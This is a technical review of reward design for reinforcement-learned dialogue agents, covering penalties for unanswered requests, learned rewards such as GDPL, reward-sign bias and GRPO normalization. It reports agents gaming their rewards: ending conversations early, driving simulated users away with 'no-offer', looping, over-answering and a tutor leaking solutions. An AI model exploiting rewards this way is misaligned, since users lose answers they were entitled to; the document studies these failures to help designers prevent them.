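The next table gives the system policy's undiscounted scores for the restaurant conversation. It assumes that the user asks for the phone number and address one at a time, and that *bye* ends the conversation, although only the user's policy could end it in the experiment. In the last column, the checks for a completed domain and a successful conversation cover only the booking.

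| What the system does | Turns | 2020 reward | Same reward, checks cover only the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, gives phone number and address | 6 | 39 | 39 |
| Books, gives only the phone number | 5 | −16 | 39 |
| Books, gives neither | 4 | −15 | 40 |
| Says *bye* at once | 1 | −11 | −11 |

Under the actual reward, skipping the address loses the agent 55 points, 54 from the checks and 1 from the late-answer penalty. If the checks ignore the requests, the best policy gives neither answer. It receives the late-answer penalty once, then ends the dialogue before the user can ask for the address.

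A late-answer penalty of 3 would make answering both requests the best choice in this example. But if the system misheard the user and needs two turns to give the phone number, the first of those turns counts as late whether the system stays or leaves. Staying adds two turn penalties without avoiding the late-answer penalty, so leaving earns more reward however large that penalty is. With a charge for each request still open at the end, answering earns more reward whenever the charge is larger than the turn penalties.

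### Did the penalty help?

Both policies started by imitating the human conversations, and reinforcement learning then improved them. The researchers tested them together on 1,000 goals, then tested each one with a rule-based partner.

| Test | Success rate | Inform F1 | Match rate | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained policies together | 49.7% → 70.1% | 73.1% → 76.3% | 82.6% → 91.0% | 6.3 → 9.0 |
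| Trained system, rule-based user | 84.2% → 87.7% | 83.3% → 79.9% | 85.8% → 89.2% | 7.8 → 7.6 |
| Trained user, rule-based system | 51.7% → 83.7% | 78.6% → 87.0% | 87.8% → 90.8% | 8.6 → 13.3 |

Most of the 20-point improvement in the first row seems to come from the simulated user's policy. Any system looks better when the user states its whole goal. With a rule-based partner, training the user raised success by 32 points, while training the system raised it by only 3.5.

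The fall in inform F1 with the rule-based user is more probably due to extra facts than to skipped requests. Success requires full recall, so at least 87.7% of the trained system's conversations had no missing answers, compared with at least 84.2% before reinforcement learning. If overall recall was between the success rate and 100%, precision was 71–82% before training and 67–73% afterwards. The reward gives the system no reason to leave out facts that the user didn't ask for.

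None of the main comparisons isolates the late-answer penalty, because the competing reinforcement-learning methods used the same reward terms. One of them added all the rewards together and used a single estimate of future reward. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with its own trained user and 86.4% with the rule-based one, so using three separate branches raised success by 3.5 and 1.3 points. Measuring the penalty's effect would require training the same policies without it.

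A conversation in the paper shows that the penalty doesn't reliably prevent dialogues from ending early. The two policies in it had trained with the same reward terms, each while its partner stayed fixed. Near the end, the user asks when the train arrives. The system replies "You're welcome", asks if there is anything else and says goodbye, and the user thanks it and leaves. According to the paper's caption, the user is at fault for not requesting the arrival time, but the recorded dialogue acts include that request.

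The reward favoured answering. The system could have given the arrival time in the same turn, which would have avoided the late-answer penalty and probably earned 5 points for completing the train domain. It had also failed to book the restaurant, so continuing the conversation could have earned it much more. The skipped request therefore seems to result from poor learning rather than from the reward.

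### Scoring each reply

Another approach is to score every reply by how much of the requested information it contains. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, trained a language model that first writes down the user's constraints, then chooses dialogue acts and writes a reply. If S is the set of values requested in a turn and Ŝ is the set the model gives, the reward for answering is

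R = (|S ∩ Ŝ| / |S|) · exp(−β · |S \ Ŝ| / |S|)

The first factor is the share of requested values that the model gave. The second shrinks as the share of missing values grows, and β controls how quickly.

When β is 1 and the user makes several requests, the last answer always adds more to the reward than the first. If the user asks for the phone number and address together, giving one earns 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.30, and giving both earns 1, so the first answer adds 0.30 and the second adds 0.70. With three requests, the answers add 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52.

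The full reward also covers the user's constraints. If the model has correctly recorded two constraints, it earns 1 for giving both answers, 0.65 for giving one and 0.50 for giving neither. In the original restaurant conversation, the user asks for the phone number and address in separate turns, so the answering reward is 1 for each answer and 0 for each skipped request.

Training treats each turn as a separate episode and applies no turn penalty. The model therefore can't raise its return by ending the conversation early, since later turns don't count toward that return. But it also gets no credit for actions that help only later, such as asking a question that narrows the search.

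When Du and colleagues removed the answering reward, the success rate on MultiWOZ fell from 92.4% to 87.5%, mostly because fewer conversations had a suitable venue. Success on this benchmark requires both a suitable venue, such as the right restaurant, and all the requested information. The share of conversations with a suitable venue fell from 96.1% to 92.1%. The share with a suitable venue but a missing answer, which is the difference between that figure and the success rate, rose only from 3.7% to 4.6%.

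Their experiment with ChatGPT found a larger difference. A small model chose the dialogue acts and passed them to ChatGPT as hints for writing the reply. When the small model was trained with an earlier method, the system offered a suitable venue in 95.3% of conversations and succeeded in 82.3%, so in 13.0% it offered the right venue but left a request unanswered. With the answering reward, that share was 3.9%. The figures for the earlier method come from a different paper, and the two methods may differ in more than their rewards.

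### Turn-level rewards compared with plain success

*Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (Tseng, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared a turn-level reward with the usual reward for overall success. Its JOUST framework trains a system and a simulated user that talk to each other in ordinary sentences. In the version with the best benchmark results, the system earned 2.5 points for answering everything the user had requested in a turn and lost 5 for leaving anything out. It also lost 5 points for failing to provide a suitable venue and 1 for repeating a question. As in Du and colleagues' method, training adjusted each turn's actions using only that turn's reward.

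The table gives results from conversations between the system and its simulated user. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Training | Suitable venue | Success rate | Suitable venue, missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| System trained on overall success | 81.4% | 70.7% | 10.7% |
| System trained on turn-level rewards | 85.6% | 70.3% | 15.3% |
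| Both trained on overall success | 82.8% | 71.6% | 11.3% |
| Both trained on turn-level rewards | 86.5% | 73.0% | 13.5% |

The turn-level rewards helped the system find suitable venues, but a larger share of conversations then lacked an answer, despite the 5-point penalty. When the system replied to users' messages from recorded conversations, however, fewer conversations had a suitable venue but a missing answer with turn-level rewards (9.7%) than with the success reward (11.2%).

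Tseng and colleagues also counted missing answers directly. They adapted the system to a new domain using 300 conversations, then trained it further with the turn-level rewards. The average rate of missing answers across five domains fell from 37.0% to 9.5%. It fell from 44.4% to 5.6% for restaurants and from 61.5% to 20.0% for hotels. But the baseline had no reinforcement learning, so a plain success reward might have reduced missing answers as much.

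A later experiment found a small advantage for plain success. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, trained a system and a simulated user built on GPT-2, an early language model. They compared three rewards:

- **Plain success** gave every turn 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed.
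- **A turn-level reward** gave 0.1 for each useful question, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition and added the share of tasks completed.
- **A rescaled turn-level reward** squeezed the same scores into the range from 0 to 1.

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 83.0% to 92.9% with the plain success reward, 91.6% with the turn-level reward and 86.4% with the rescaled version.

This result is evidence against assuming that a more detailed reward is always better. It is weak evidence about penalizing missing answers, because the turn-level reward didn't specifically penalize them. Plain success already required the system to answer every request, so the detailed terms could add little. The 1.3-point gap between the first two rewards is also about as large as chance could produce in 1,000 conversations.

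Rescaling the reward caused the larger drop. It turned a score of −0.5 into 0.38, so training treated a bad turn as mildly good. The formula that Liu and colleagues used makes any action with a positive reward more likely, which may explain why the rescaled reward worked poorly. If training uses a formula like this, a designer who adds a penalty for unanswered requests needs to check that the total reward is still negative when the agent skips one.

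Changes outside the reward can have a larger effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a system that collects phone numbers from users, described in *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialog System*. The system received 2 for success and −1 for failure, and lost 0.05 for an action that didn't suit what the user had just done. Training it with two simulated users instead of one raised its success rate from 84.1% to 94.6%.

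### The opposite failure

A reward that penalizes missing answers but not extra ones encourages the agent to give information the user didn't request. A user who asked for a phone number then has to pick it out from opening hours, prices and postcodes, which is especially tiresome during a call.

The table compares three scores for one reply when the user has asked for both the phone number and the address.

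| Reply | Du and colleagues' answering reward, β = 1 | JOUST's answering reward | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number and address | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Phone number only | 0.30 | −5 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Nine facts, including both | 1 | 2.5 | 0.36 |

Only F1 distinguishes the last reply from the first, because each unwanted fact lowers precision.

If a designer used F1 as a reward, the agent would have to weigh the risk of leaving out a requested detail against the risk of giving an unrequested one. Suppose the user has certainly asked for the phone number and may also have asked for the address. If the agent gives only the phone number, F1 is 1 when the user asked for only that and 0.67 when the user asked for both. If it gives both, these scores are reversed. The agent should therefore include the address only if the user is more than 50% likely to have asked for it. With a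 reward based on recall alone, the agent would do better to include the address however unlikely the user was to have asked for it.

A missing answer is usually worse than an extra one, so a designer may want to penalize it more. Eberhart and McMillan (2021), in *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, did this for a system that helps programmers find functions in a software library. The system lost 10 points for not responding to an explicit request, such as one for a function's documentation. If nobody had asked, it lost 0.3 points for showing a list of results and 0.5 for showing a function's full documentation. It also lost 1 point per turn and earned 10 for finding the right function.

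The trained policy answered these requests reliably. For one library, the researchers recorded the policy's actions over 1,000 simulated conversations and compared them with what a rule-based policy, which always answered explicit requests for information, would have done in the same situations. The rule-based policy would have given information about a function 1,575 times, and the trained policy did the same each time.

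This is encouraging evidence for a large penalty per unanswered request, although Eberhart and McMillan didn't train a version without it. The task was also easier than most, because the policy could see the user's latest act and had a matching action for each kind of request. The policy could ignore a request, but only the user could end the conversation.

The small penalties didn't stop the policy from volunteering information. It suggested a function along with its full documentation 969 times, while the rules would have done so only 89 times in the same situations. This may have been sensible under the reward. Showing the documentation unasked loses 0.5 points but avoids a turn penalty of 1 if the user would otherwise have asked for it, so it increases the expected reward if it saves a turn more than half the time. An F1 term has the same limitation, since an agent will still over-answer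 if the turns it saves are worth more than the lost precision.

Some extra facts are also useful. In a conversation that Du and colleagues print, the user asks for "more info" about a restaurant. Their system gives the address, postcode and phone number, while a competing system gives only the phone number. In the original conversation, the user's next message asks for the address.

Their system didn't over-answer badly, even though its reward allowed it to. On a set of conversations with an in-car assistant, its F1 for requested information was 86.1%, compared with 83.6% for the best competing system. Their training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning, which may have kept it from reciting everything.

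### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems that choose among fixed dialogue acts don't necessarily penalize each unanswered request. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, still used a version of the standard reward on MultiWOZ. The system earned 60 points for completing every domain and 5 for completing only one. It lost 30 points for failure and 1 for each turn, with a limit of 30 turns.

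An ordinary PPO policy trained this way had a recall of 71% and a precision of 43%, so it missed more than a quarter of what it should have given, and more than half of what it gave was unwanted. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to infer constraints that the user had implied but not stated, and added them to the policy's state. Their best version had a recall of 84%, a precision of 66% and a success rate of 72.1%, compared with a success rate of 38.2% for PPO. The reward had no new term for unanswered requests, so both kinds of error fell because the policy had better information about the user's goal.

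They warn that short conversations may be failures that ended too soon, but their averages suggest that this wasn't the main problem here. PPO's successful conversations averaged 13.2 turns and all its conversations together averaged 20.9, so the failed ones averaged about 26. The best version's failed conversations averaged almost 30 turns, so nearly all of them must have run until the limit.

A designer can also teach a reward model to recognise missing answers. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a reward model that learns to tell appropriate replies from inappropriate ones. Some of the inappropriate examples are replies to a user who asked for several things, with one of the answers removed at random. The model therefore trains on replies that are incomplete but otherwise correct, as a policy's replies would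 be if it skipped a request.

Designers of voice agents can measure lateness in seconds. *Duopra* (2026) trains an agent that can listen and speak at the same time. The agent loses nothing if it starts speaking within three seconds of the end of the user's request, 0.2 if it takes four to six seconds, and 1 if it takes longer or never responds. It also earns up to 0.2, depending on the share of requested steps it carries out correctly, and loses 0.15 each time it asks for something optional or already given. If the user requests five steps, the step-coverage term adds only 0.04 per step, so other parts of the reward have to provide most of the incentive to finish.

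*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) penalizes unanswered requests between language-model agents that each hold different information. An agent loses 0.10 if it leaves a request pending that it could have answered. It also loses 0.05 for each speaking turn, but training compares several possible responses for the same turn and subtracts their average score, so this penalty cancels out. The penalty for an unanswered request doesn't cancel, because some of the responses answer the request and others don't.

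## Can the reward be learned from human conversations?

A designer who writes a reward by hand has to decide in advance what each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from recordings of people doing the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat training a language model's reward model on human data as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Takanobu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to dialogue policies in Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL). GDPL greatly raised success with one simulator, but later work found that it could also produce a policy that made users leave early.

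### How the method works

GDPL uses the MultiWOZ conversations, in which one person played the user and another played the system. It breaks them into turns, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the person playing the system took. One neural network, the reward estimator, gives each state-action pair a score f(s, a). Another is the policy, which gives each action a probability π(a|s). The policy starts by imitating the human actions, and training then repeats five steps:

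1. Draw some human conversations at random.
2. Have the policy talk to a simulated user.
3. Adjust the estimator so that the human turns score higher than the policy's turns.
4. Score each of the policy's turns with the updated estimator.
5. Adjust the policy so that it earns higher scores.

The estimator's objective is to maximise

(average f over human turns) − (average f over the policy's turns)

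and the policy's objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The log term gives a larger bonus to actions that have a low probability under the policy, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too soon. An action with a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.69. Researchers call this kind of training adversarial because each network's progress makes the other's objective harder to achieve.

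The estimator has no access to the user's goal and, unlike the success predictor that Su and colleagues trained, needs no user ratings. The reward contains no completion signal or turn penalty. Whether the agent is rewarded for answering a request depends on what people did in the recordings. The state shows that the user has asked for a phone number, so if people nearly always gave the number at that point, giving it should score higher than saying goodbye.

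### Results with two simulators

With a rule-based simulated user, GDPL succeeded in 86.5% of conversations and averaged 7.64 turns. The same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward succeeded in 59.1%. When GDPL received the sum of its learned rewards only at the last turn, success fell to 76.4%. This change doesn't affect a conversation's total reward before discounting, so the 10-point drop probably reflects slower learning. The other 17 points of GDPL's advantage remain even when all the reward arrives at the end, so they seem to come from which behavior the learned reward reinforces.

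Of 979 test conversations in which the user asked for information, 76 (8%) ended with at least one request unanswered. Under the learned reward, these 76 had an average return of −100, compared with 8.4 for conversations in which every request was answered.

That severe penalty may mostly be for getting stuck rather than for missing answers. Takanobu and colleagues found that most long conversations failed, and one that lost 3 points a turn for 40 turns would score about −100. The average doesn't show how the estimator would score a short conversation that left out one answer. Takanobu and colleagues also found that all the policies they tested, including GDPL, had many more conversations of under three turns than people did.

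With a neural simulator, GDPL's success rate was only 19.7% and its conversations averaged 22.43 turns, partly because the simulator sometimes gave unreasonable replies. But GDPL's lead over the hand-written reward also shrank from 27 points to 1.4, which is too small to be reliable evidence of any advantage.

GDPL also did worse in the complete system mentioned earlier, where its overall success rate was 54.1%. In a smaller test, Takanobu and colleagues found that the system with GDPL succeeded for 60% of users who needed help in one domain and 21% of those who needed help in three. With hand-written rules, it succeeded for 87% and 69% of these groups.

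### Looping, then leaving

In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) retrained GDPL to find out what its adversarial part contributes. They trained each version for 50 epochs (rounds of training) with five random seeds and tested it on 1,000 simulated conversations after every epoch.

One version removed the second half of the estimator's objective, so training no longer lowered the scores of the policy's own turns. The estimator could then improve without limit by raising the score of everything people did. Every turn that resembled a human one earned a positive reward, so the policy could collect more reward by prolonging the conversation.

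The system learned to repeat itself in a loop. In the paper's example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant, and the system keeps replying, "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" As training went on, conversations got longer and more of them contained a loop. The user's request goes unanswered here too, but the conversation is far too long rather than too short.

The full version of GDPL prevents this. Its estimator lowers the score of any state-action pair that is more common in the policy's conversations than in human ones. A reply that the policy repeats ten times soon becomes far more common than in the human conversations, so its score turns negative and the policy no longer gains reward by repeating it.

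But the full version got worse after epoch 10. The policy increasingly used *no-offer*, which tells the user that nothing matched. The simulated user ended the conversation as soon as it received that act, leaving any remaining questions unanswered and bookings unmade. When Shimoyama and colleagues removed the conversations containing *no-offer* from the human data and retrained GDPL, the decline did not occur.

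The human data and the simulator seem to have caused this together. When people talk to each other, *no-offer* need not end the conversation. In an example from Takanobu and colleagues, the system reports that there is no cheap five-star hotel, and the user decides on a four-star one even if it is a bit expensive. An estimator trained on such conversations can learn that *no-offer* is a normal reply, but in the simulator it becomes a way to end the conversation. Shimoyama and colleagues used the code released for GDPL, so their finding also makes it more likely that GP-MBCM's three-turn conversations ended in the same way.

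They attribute the rise in *no-offer* to mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which a network produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. The rewards may also have contributed. If the policy loses several points for each turn of a stuck conversation, it gains by making the user leave.

### Replacing the adversarial part

Shimoyama and colleagues' alternative trains the estimator first and then leaves it fixed while the policy learns. The estimator learns to distinguish human state-action pairs from random ones, with ten random pairs for each human pair. From this it estimates p(s, a), which is higher for pairs that are more typical of people. The policy's reward at each turn is then

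−L, if it has already taken the same action in the same state during this conversation;

log p(s, a) − m − log π(a|s), otherwise.

They set L to 30,000, so any repetition brings a very large penalty. They estimated m, the lowest possible log p, from 1,000 random pairs. Subtracting m keeps the other rewards positive, so the policy doesn't gain by ending the conversation early.

This version rarely looped, never ended a conversation with *no-offer*, and reached a higher success rate than GDPL. Its conversations also got shorter during training, so the positive rewards didn't lead it to stall in less repetitive ways.

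The version that looped also never ended a conversation with *no-offer*, although its human data still contained that act. Both versions had positive rewards and no adversarial training, so either difference from GDPL could explain the result. Keeping the adversarial training and adding a constant to every reward would separate the two explanations.

Outside the simulator, the repetition penalty could penalize correct replies. Suppose a user on a bad line has to ask for the phone number three times. The policy may be in the same state the second and third times, because the user's request and the system's previous action are the same both times. Giving the number both times would then lose 30,000 points, and almost any other reply would score higher.

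### Why the sign of the reward matters

The training objective for GDPL's estimator depends only on the difference between two average scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This is a weakness, because the constant does change how much reward the policy gets for each extra turn.

The table shows this for the restaurant conversation, with no discounting and no log term. Suppose the estimator scores an ordinary turn 0, a wasted turn −0.5, and a *bye* that ignores the user's questions −1.

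| What the system does | Turns | Original scores | 1 subtracted from every score | 1 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both requests, then *bye* | 6 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Skips both requests, then *bye* | 4 | −1 | −5 | 3 |
| Wastes two turns, answers both, then *bye* | 8 | −1 | −9 | 7 |

All three sets of scores distinguish human turns from the policy's turns equally well. But the best policy answers promptly under the original scores, skips both requests under the lower scores, and stalls under the higher scores. Whatever else the estimator has learned, rewards that are always negative favour ending the conversation, and rewards that are always positive favour continuing it.

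Researchers first studied this problem in robots and simulated agents that learn by imitation. In many of these methods, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert being imitated, and a formula converts D into the agent's reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared the usual formulas in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, while log D is never positive. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so ending is worth zero, the worst possible value under −log(1 − D) and the best under log D.

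In their smallest example, an agent is two steps from its goal. It can go straight there, or take one step, go back and then go to the goal. Even when the discriminator has fully adapted to the detour, the reward is 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last step and zero for the step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total reward is 0.77 for the direct route and 1.06 for the detour.

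The sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator learns. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because success in that task largely means staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

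Allowing both positive and negative rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's, so most of the agent's rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then often end the episode early to avoid further negative rewards.

Their remedy is to learn a reward for the final state as well, and to count it as though the agent stayed there forever. With γ = 0.99, adding the hidden constant c to every score, including the final state's, then adds 100c to every episode regardless of its length, so the constant no longer affects when it is best to stop.

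### When there is more than one way to finish

A conversation can end well or badly, and a single final state doesn't distinguish the two. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this in small grid worlds. In one task, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. The second task resembles a conversation in which the agent can say *bye* before answering.

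| Reward | Success, four doors | Success, red then blue |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive | 93% | 83% |
| Never positive, untrained discriminator | 38% | 0% |
| Learned reward for the final state | 26% | 70% |
| Either sign: log D − log(1 − D) | 97% | 91% |

With four doors, the learned reward for the final state did about as well as picking a door at random. The reward that could take either sign did best. However, each figure comes from only 60 test runs, so the gap between 97% and 93% is about two runs.

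Jena and colleagues also give a short proof that rewards that can be positive or negative favour finishing the task properly. The proof assumes that every expert action earns R and every other action earns −R. GDPL's scores can also be positive or negative, but its policy still learned to make users leave. That assumption doesn't hold for GDPL, because *no-offer* is an expert action in some states and an imperfect estimator may score it highly in others.

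Similar biases affect language models that receive a reward for each step of their reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model can earn a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies caps every step's reward at zero, and another uses only the difference between neighbouring steps' rewards, so that most of the rewards cancel when added up. *Stop Summation* (2025) also describes the opposite bias, in which one way of comparing answers penalizes those with more steps even when their total scores are equal. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards rose quickly while the answers became repetitive and less accurate. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average reward per step when it trains its reward model, which keeps the number of steps from inflating the score.

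### What the human data and the simulator pass on

A learned reward needs many good examples. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, reran GDPL with different amounts of MultiWOZ data. They compared it with two policies trained only by imitation, one using the same network as GDPL and the other an improved network.

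| Share of the human data | Same network, imitation only | GDPL | Improved network, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| 40% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 79.4% |
| 70% | 53.6% | 73.3% | 85.1% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 81.7% | 86.3% |

The learned reward raised the original network's success rate by 24 points with all the data, but made the policy worse with a tenth of it. The improved network outperformed GDPL at every data size, without a reward or a simulator during training, and gave 94% of the requested information, against GDPL's 89%. Part of GDPL's advantage over hand-written rewards may therefore come from compensating for a weak policy network.

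People who read pairs of conversations nevertheless preferred GDPL to the improved network by 50 to 42, with 8 ties. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information annoyed the judges, although a margin that small could be due to chance.

A missing answer in the recordings teaches the estimator that ignoring a request is normal if the person playing the system overlooked a question, but not if the user forgot to ask, because the state then contains no request. The recordings also contain many unnecessary answers. Only 54% of the facts that the people playing the system gave were among the requests in the users' goals, and an estimator that learns from the extra facts may reward over-answering.

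More realistic simulated users could remove exits such as the one after *no-offer*. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trains language models to predict what a person will say next, and one version learns directly from the probability it gives to the real reply. Such a simulator might continue after *no-offer* where people usually do, but it would still need testing against a policy that behaves unlike anyone in the recordings.

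Designers can also combine a learned reward with a check of the user's goal. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a discriminator first, froze it, and added the log of its output to the usual 80/−40 reward at each turn. Some of the discriminator's negative training examples paired a real state with the wrong action, which could include a question followed by an irrelevant reply. The success rate of a DQN policy rose from 87.0% to 98.5%, and its average conversation length fell from 15.0 turns to 11.0. Two methods that kept updating the reward during policy training levelled off at about 81% in the same experiments, below a policy trained only to imitate the same human examples.

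Because log D is never positive, the combined reward still penalizes every turn, and the penalty is larger when the action looks less human. The check on the user's goal makes finishing worthwhile despite these penalties. If that check covered only the booking, the extra penalty could strengthen the agent's incentive to end the dialogue before answering the user's requests.

Before training a policy, a developer can test whether the learned reward favours ending conversations early. The developer takes successful human conversations, replaces one answer and everything after it with a goodbye, and compares the total rewards of the two versions. If the shortened version often scores higher, the reward has this bias, however well it distinguishes human turns from artificial ones.

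## Do language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning skip requests?

As with the older policies, no published study appears to have counted how often a trained language-model agent ends a conversation without answering a request it could have answered. Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe how to reward such agents and how often they succeed, and a few report related faults, such as agents that repeat themselves until time runs out. The closest evidence is of a different omission, in which one agent, after training, usually went ahead without the customer's confirmation if the confirmation got lost.

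A language-model agent writes text instead of choosing from a list of dialogue acts, and each turn is either a message to the user or a tool call. Its state is the whole conversation, including tool results. The simulated user is a second language model that generates unscripted replies from a written description of what the customer wants.

In some of these set-ups, the agent can't end the conversation. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates practice tasks in fields such as travel and banking. Each conversation stops when the simulated user sends a stop signal or has strayed too far from the task to recover, or after 50 turns. An agent could still learn to make the user leave, as GDPL did with *no-offer*. Other designers let the agent end the conversation, and some reward it for doing so.

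### Comparing conversations in groups

Most of these agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, usually four or eight, in separate conversations. Each conversation gets a reward R, typically 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes everything the agent wrote in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every turn of a conversation gets the same advantage.

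The table gives the advantages for two groups of four attempts, with a limit of 16 turns. The last two columns add either a turn penalty of 0.02 or a bonus of 0.1 for ending before the limit.

| Group | Result | Turns | Outcome only | With turn penalty | With ending bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two succeed | success | 6 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Two succeed | success | 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
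| Two succeed | failure | 2 | −1.00 | −0.72 | −0.90 |
| Two succeed | failure | 16 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.09 |
| All fail | failure | 2 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| All fail | failure | 6 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| All fail | failure | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| All fail | failure | 16 | 0 | −1.57 | −1.73 |

If the reward depends only on the outcome, the two-turn failure and the 16-turn failure both get −1, so the agent gains nothing by failing sooner. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

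A turn penalty makes only a modest difference when some attempts succeed. When they all fail, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by σ scales those small differences up to a standard deviation of 1. The two-turn failure then gets an advantage of 1.18, more than either success in the other group. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because σ shrinks with it. At 0.0002 per turn, the advantages in the second group would be almost exactly the same.

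With the older rewards, by contrast, a designer could make the turn penalty harmless by keeping it small relative to the reward for success. Language models usually start training with some ability to do the task, which limits the damage, but hard tasks still produce groups with no successes. Designers can avoid the stretching by subtracting μ without dividing by σ. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, dealt with a similar problem in comparing individual turns by dividing by the spread of rewards for the whole task, because a comparison between two turns would otherwise always give +1 and −1.

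The stretching also matters when every attempt succeeds. Suppose the check doesn't cover the user's request for a phone number. All four attempts may then pass, and with a turn penalty the shortest gets the highest advantage, even though it may well be the one that skipped the number. If the reward depends only on the outcome, all four get an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages answering, and whether the agent answers depends mainly on the habits it already had.

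### Bonuses for ending the conversation

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used an ending bonus like the one in the table to discourage overly long dialogues. They trained a language model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics, with eight conversations per problem and at most 16 turns in each. Only the tutor could end a conversation, and it received a reward of 0.1 for doing so before the limit.

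The main safeguard against the tutor leaving too soon is a test after the conversation. The simulated student attempts the problem eight times, and each correct answer adds 0.125 to the tutor's reward. If continuing to the turn limit led to one more correct answer, that would add more than the 0.1 bonus for leaving earlier. The tutor can usually finish helping and still get the bonus, because the bonus is the same at the third turn as at the fifteenth, whereas a turn penalty would have favoured leaving at the third.

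The other safeguards are weaker. The tutor is instructed not to end conversations prematurely, but nothing in the reward enforces this directly. Language-model judges also read each conversation, and in the main version the tutor loses λ points if any judge rejects the conversation. They check whether the tutor gives away the answer, talks too much or sends incomplete messages, but their criteria don't mention ending too soon. A large λ could even encourage ending early, since a tutor that leaves after one question hasn't given away the answer.

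The students benefited from the conversations. On 500 test problems, their share of correct answers rose by 36.2 percentage points with a tutor trained at λ = 0 and by 21.2 points with one trained at λ = 1.5, compared with 11.3 points for the same model before training. A tutor that usually ended the conversation at once would be very unlikely to produce such gains. Under a stricter version of the reward, removing the term for the student's correct answers cut the improvement from at least 12.6 points to 7.6.

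The tutor trained at λ = 0 learned a different shortcut, giving away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 5.4% at λ = 1.5. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report how long the conversations were or how often the tutor ended them, so the effect of the 0.1 bonus is unknown.

*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) attaches conditions to the agent's bonus for ending a call. The agent, which handles calls to a bank, should look up the caller's account to check their identity, use the tool that fits the request, explain the result and then end the call. A second model plays the customer and earns reward by misleading the agent into using the wrong tool. A third model judges the finished call.

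| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes output in the correct format, including its reasoning | +0.5 |
| Writes unreadable output | −3.0 |
| Chooses the right tool | +1.0 |
| Chooses the wrong tool | −1.0 |
| Invents a tool | −1.5 |
| Skips the identity check | −1.2 |
| Never uses the tool the request needs | −1.8 |
| Ends the call after the full sequence of steps | +1.0 |
| Receives the judge's score for the whole call | −2 to +2 |

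The reward also includes terms for individual steps, such as checking the account first, and a penalty for calls that continue past the seventh step.

An agent that hangs up before doing anything useful misses the ending bonus and loses 3 points for the two skipped steps. The paper states that these deductions keep the signal negative whenever the agent misses a required step. The total can still be positive, however, because the correct format and the right tool earn 1.5 points, more than the 1.2 lost by skipping the identity check. Doing the check is still better by 2.2 points, because it avoids the deduction and makes the ending bonus available.

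The required sequence includes only one tool for the customer's request, so if a caller wants to dispute a charge and also find out why their card was declined, the agent could earn the ending bonus after dealing with the dispute alone. The judge would then have to penalise the skipped question.

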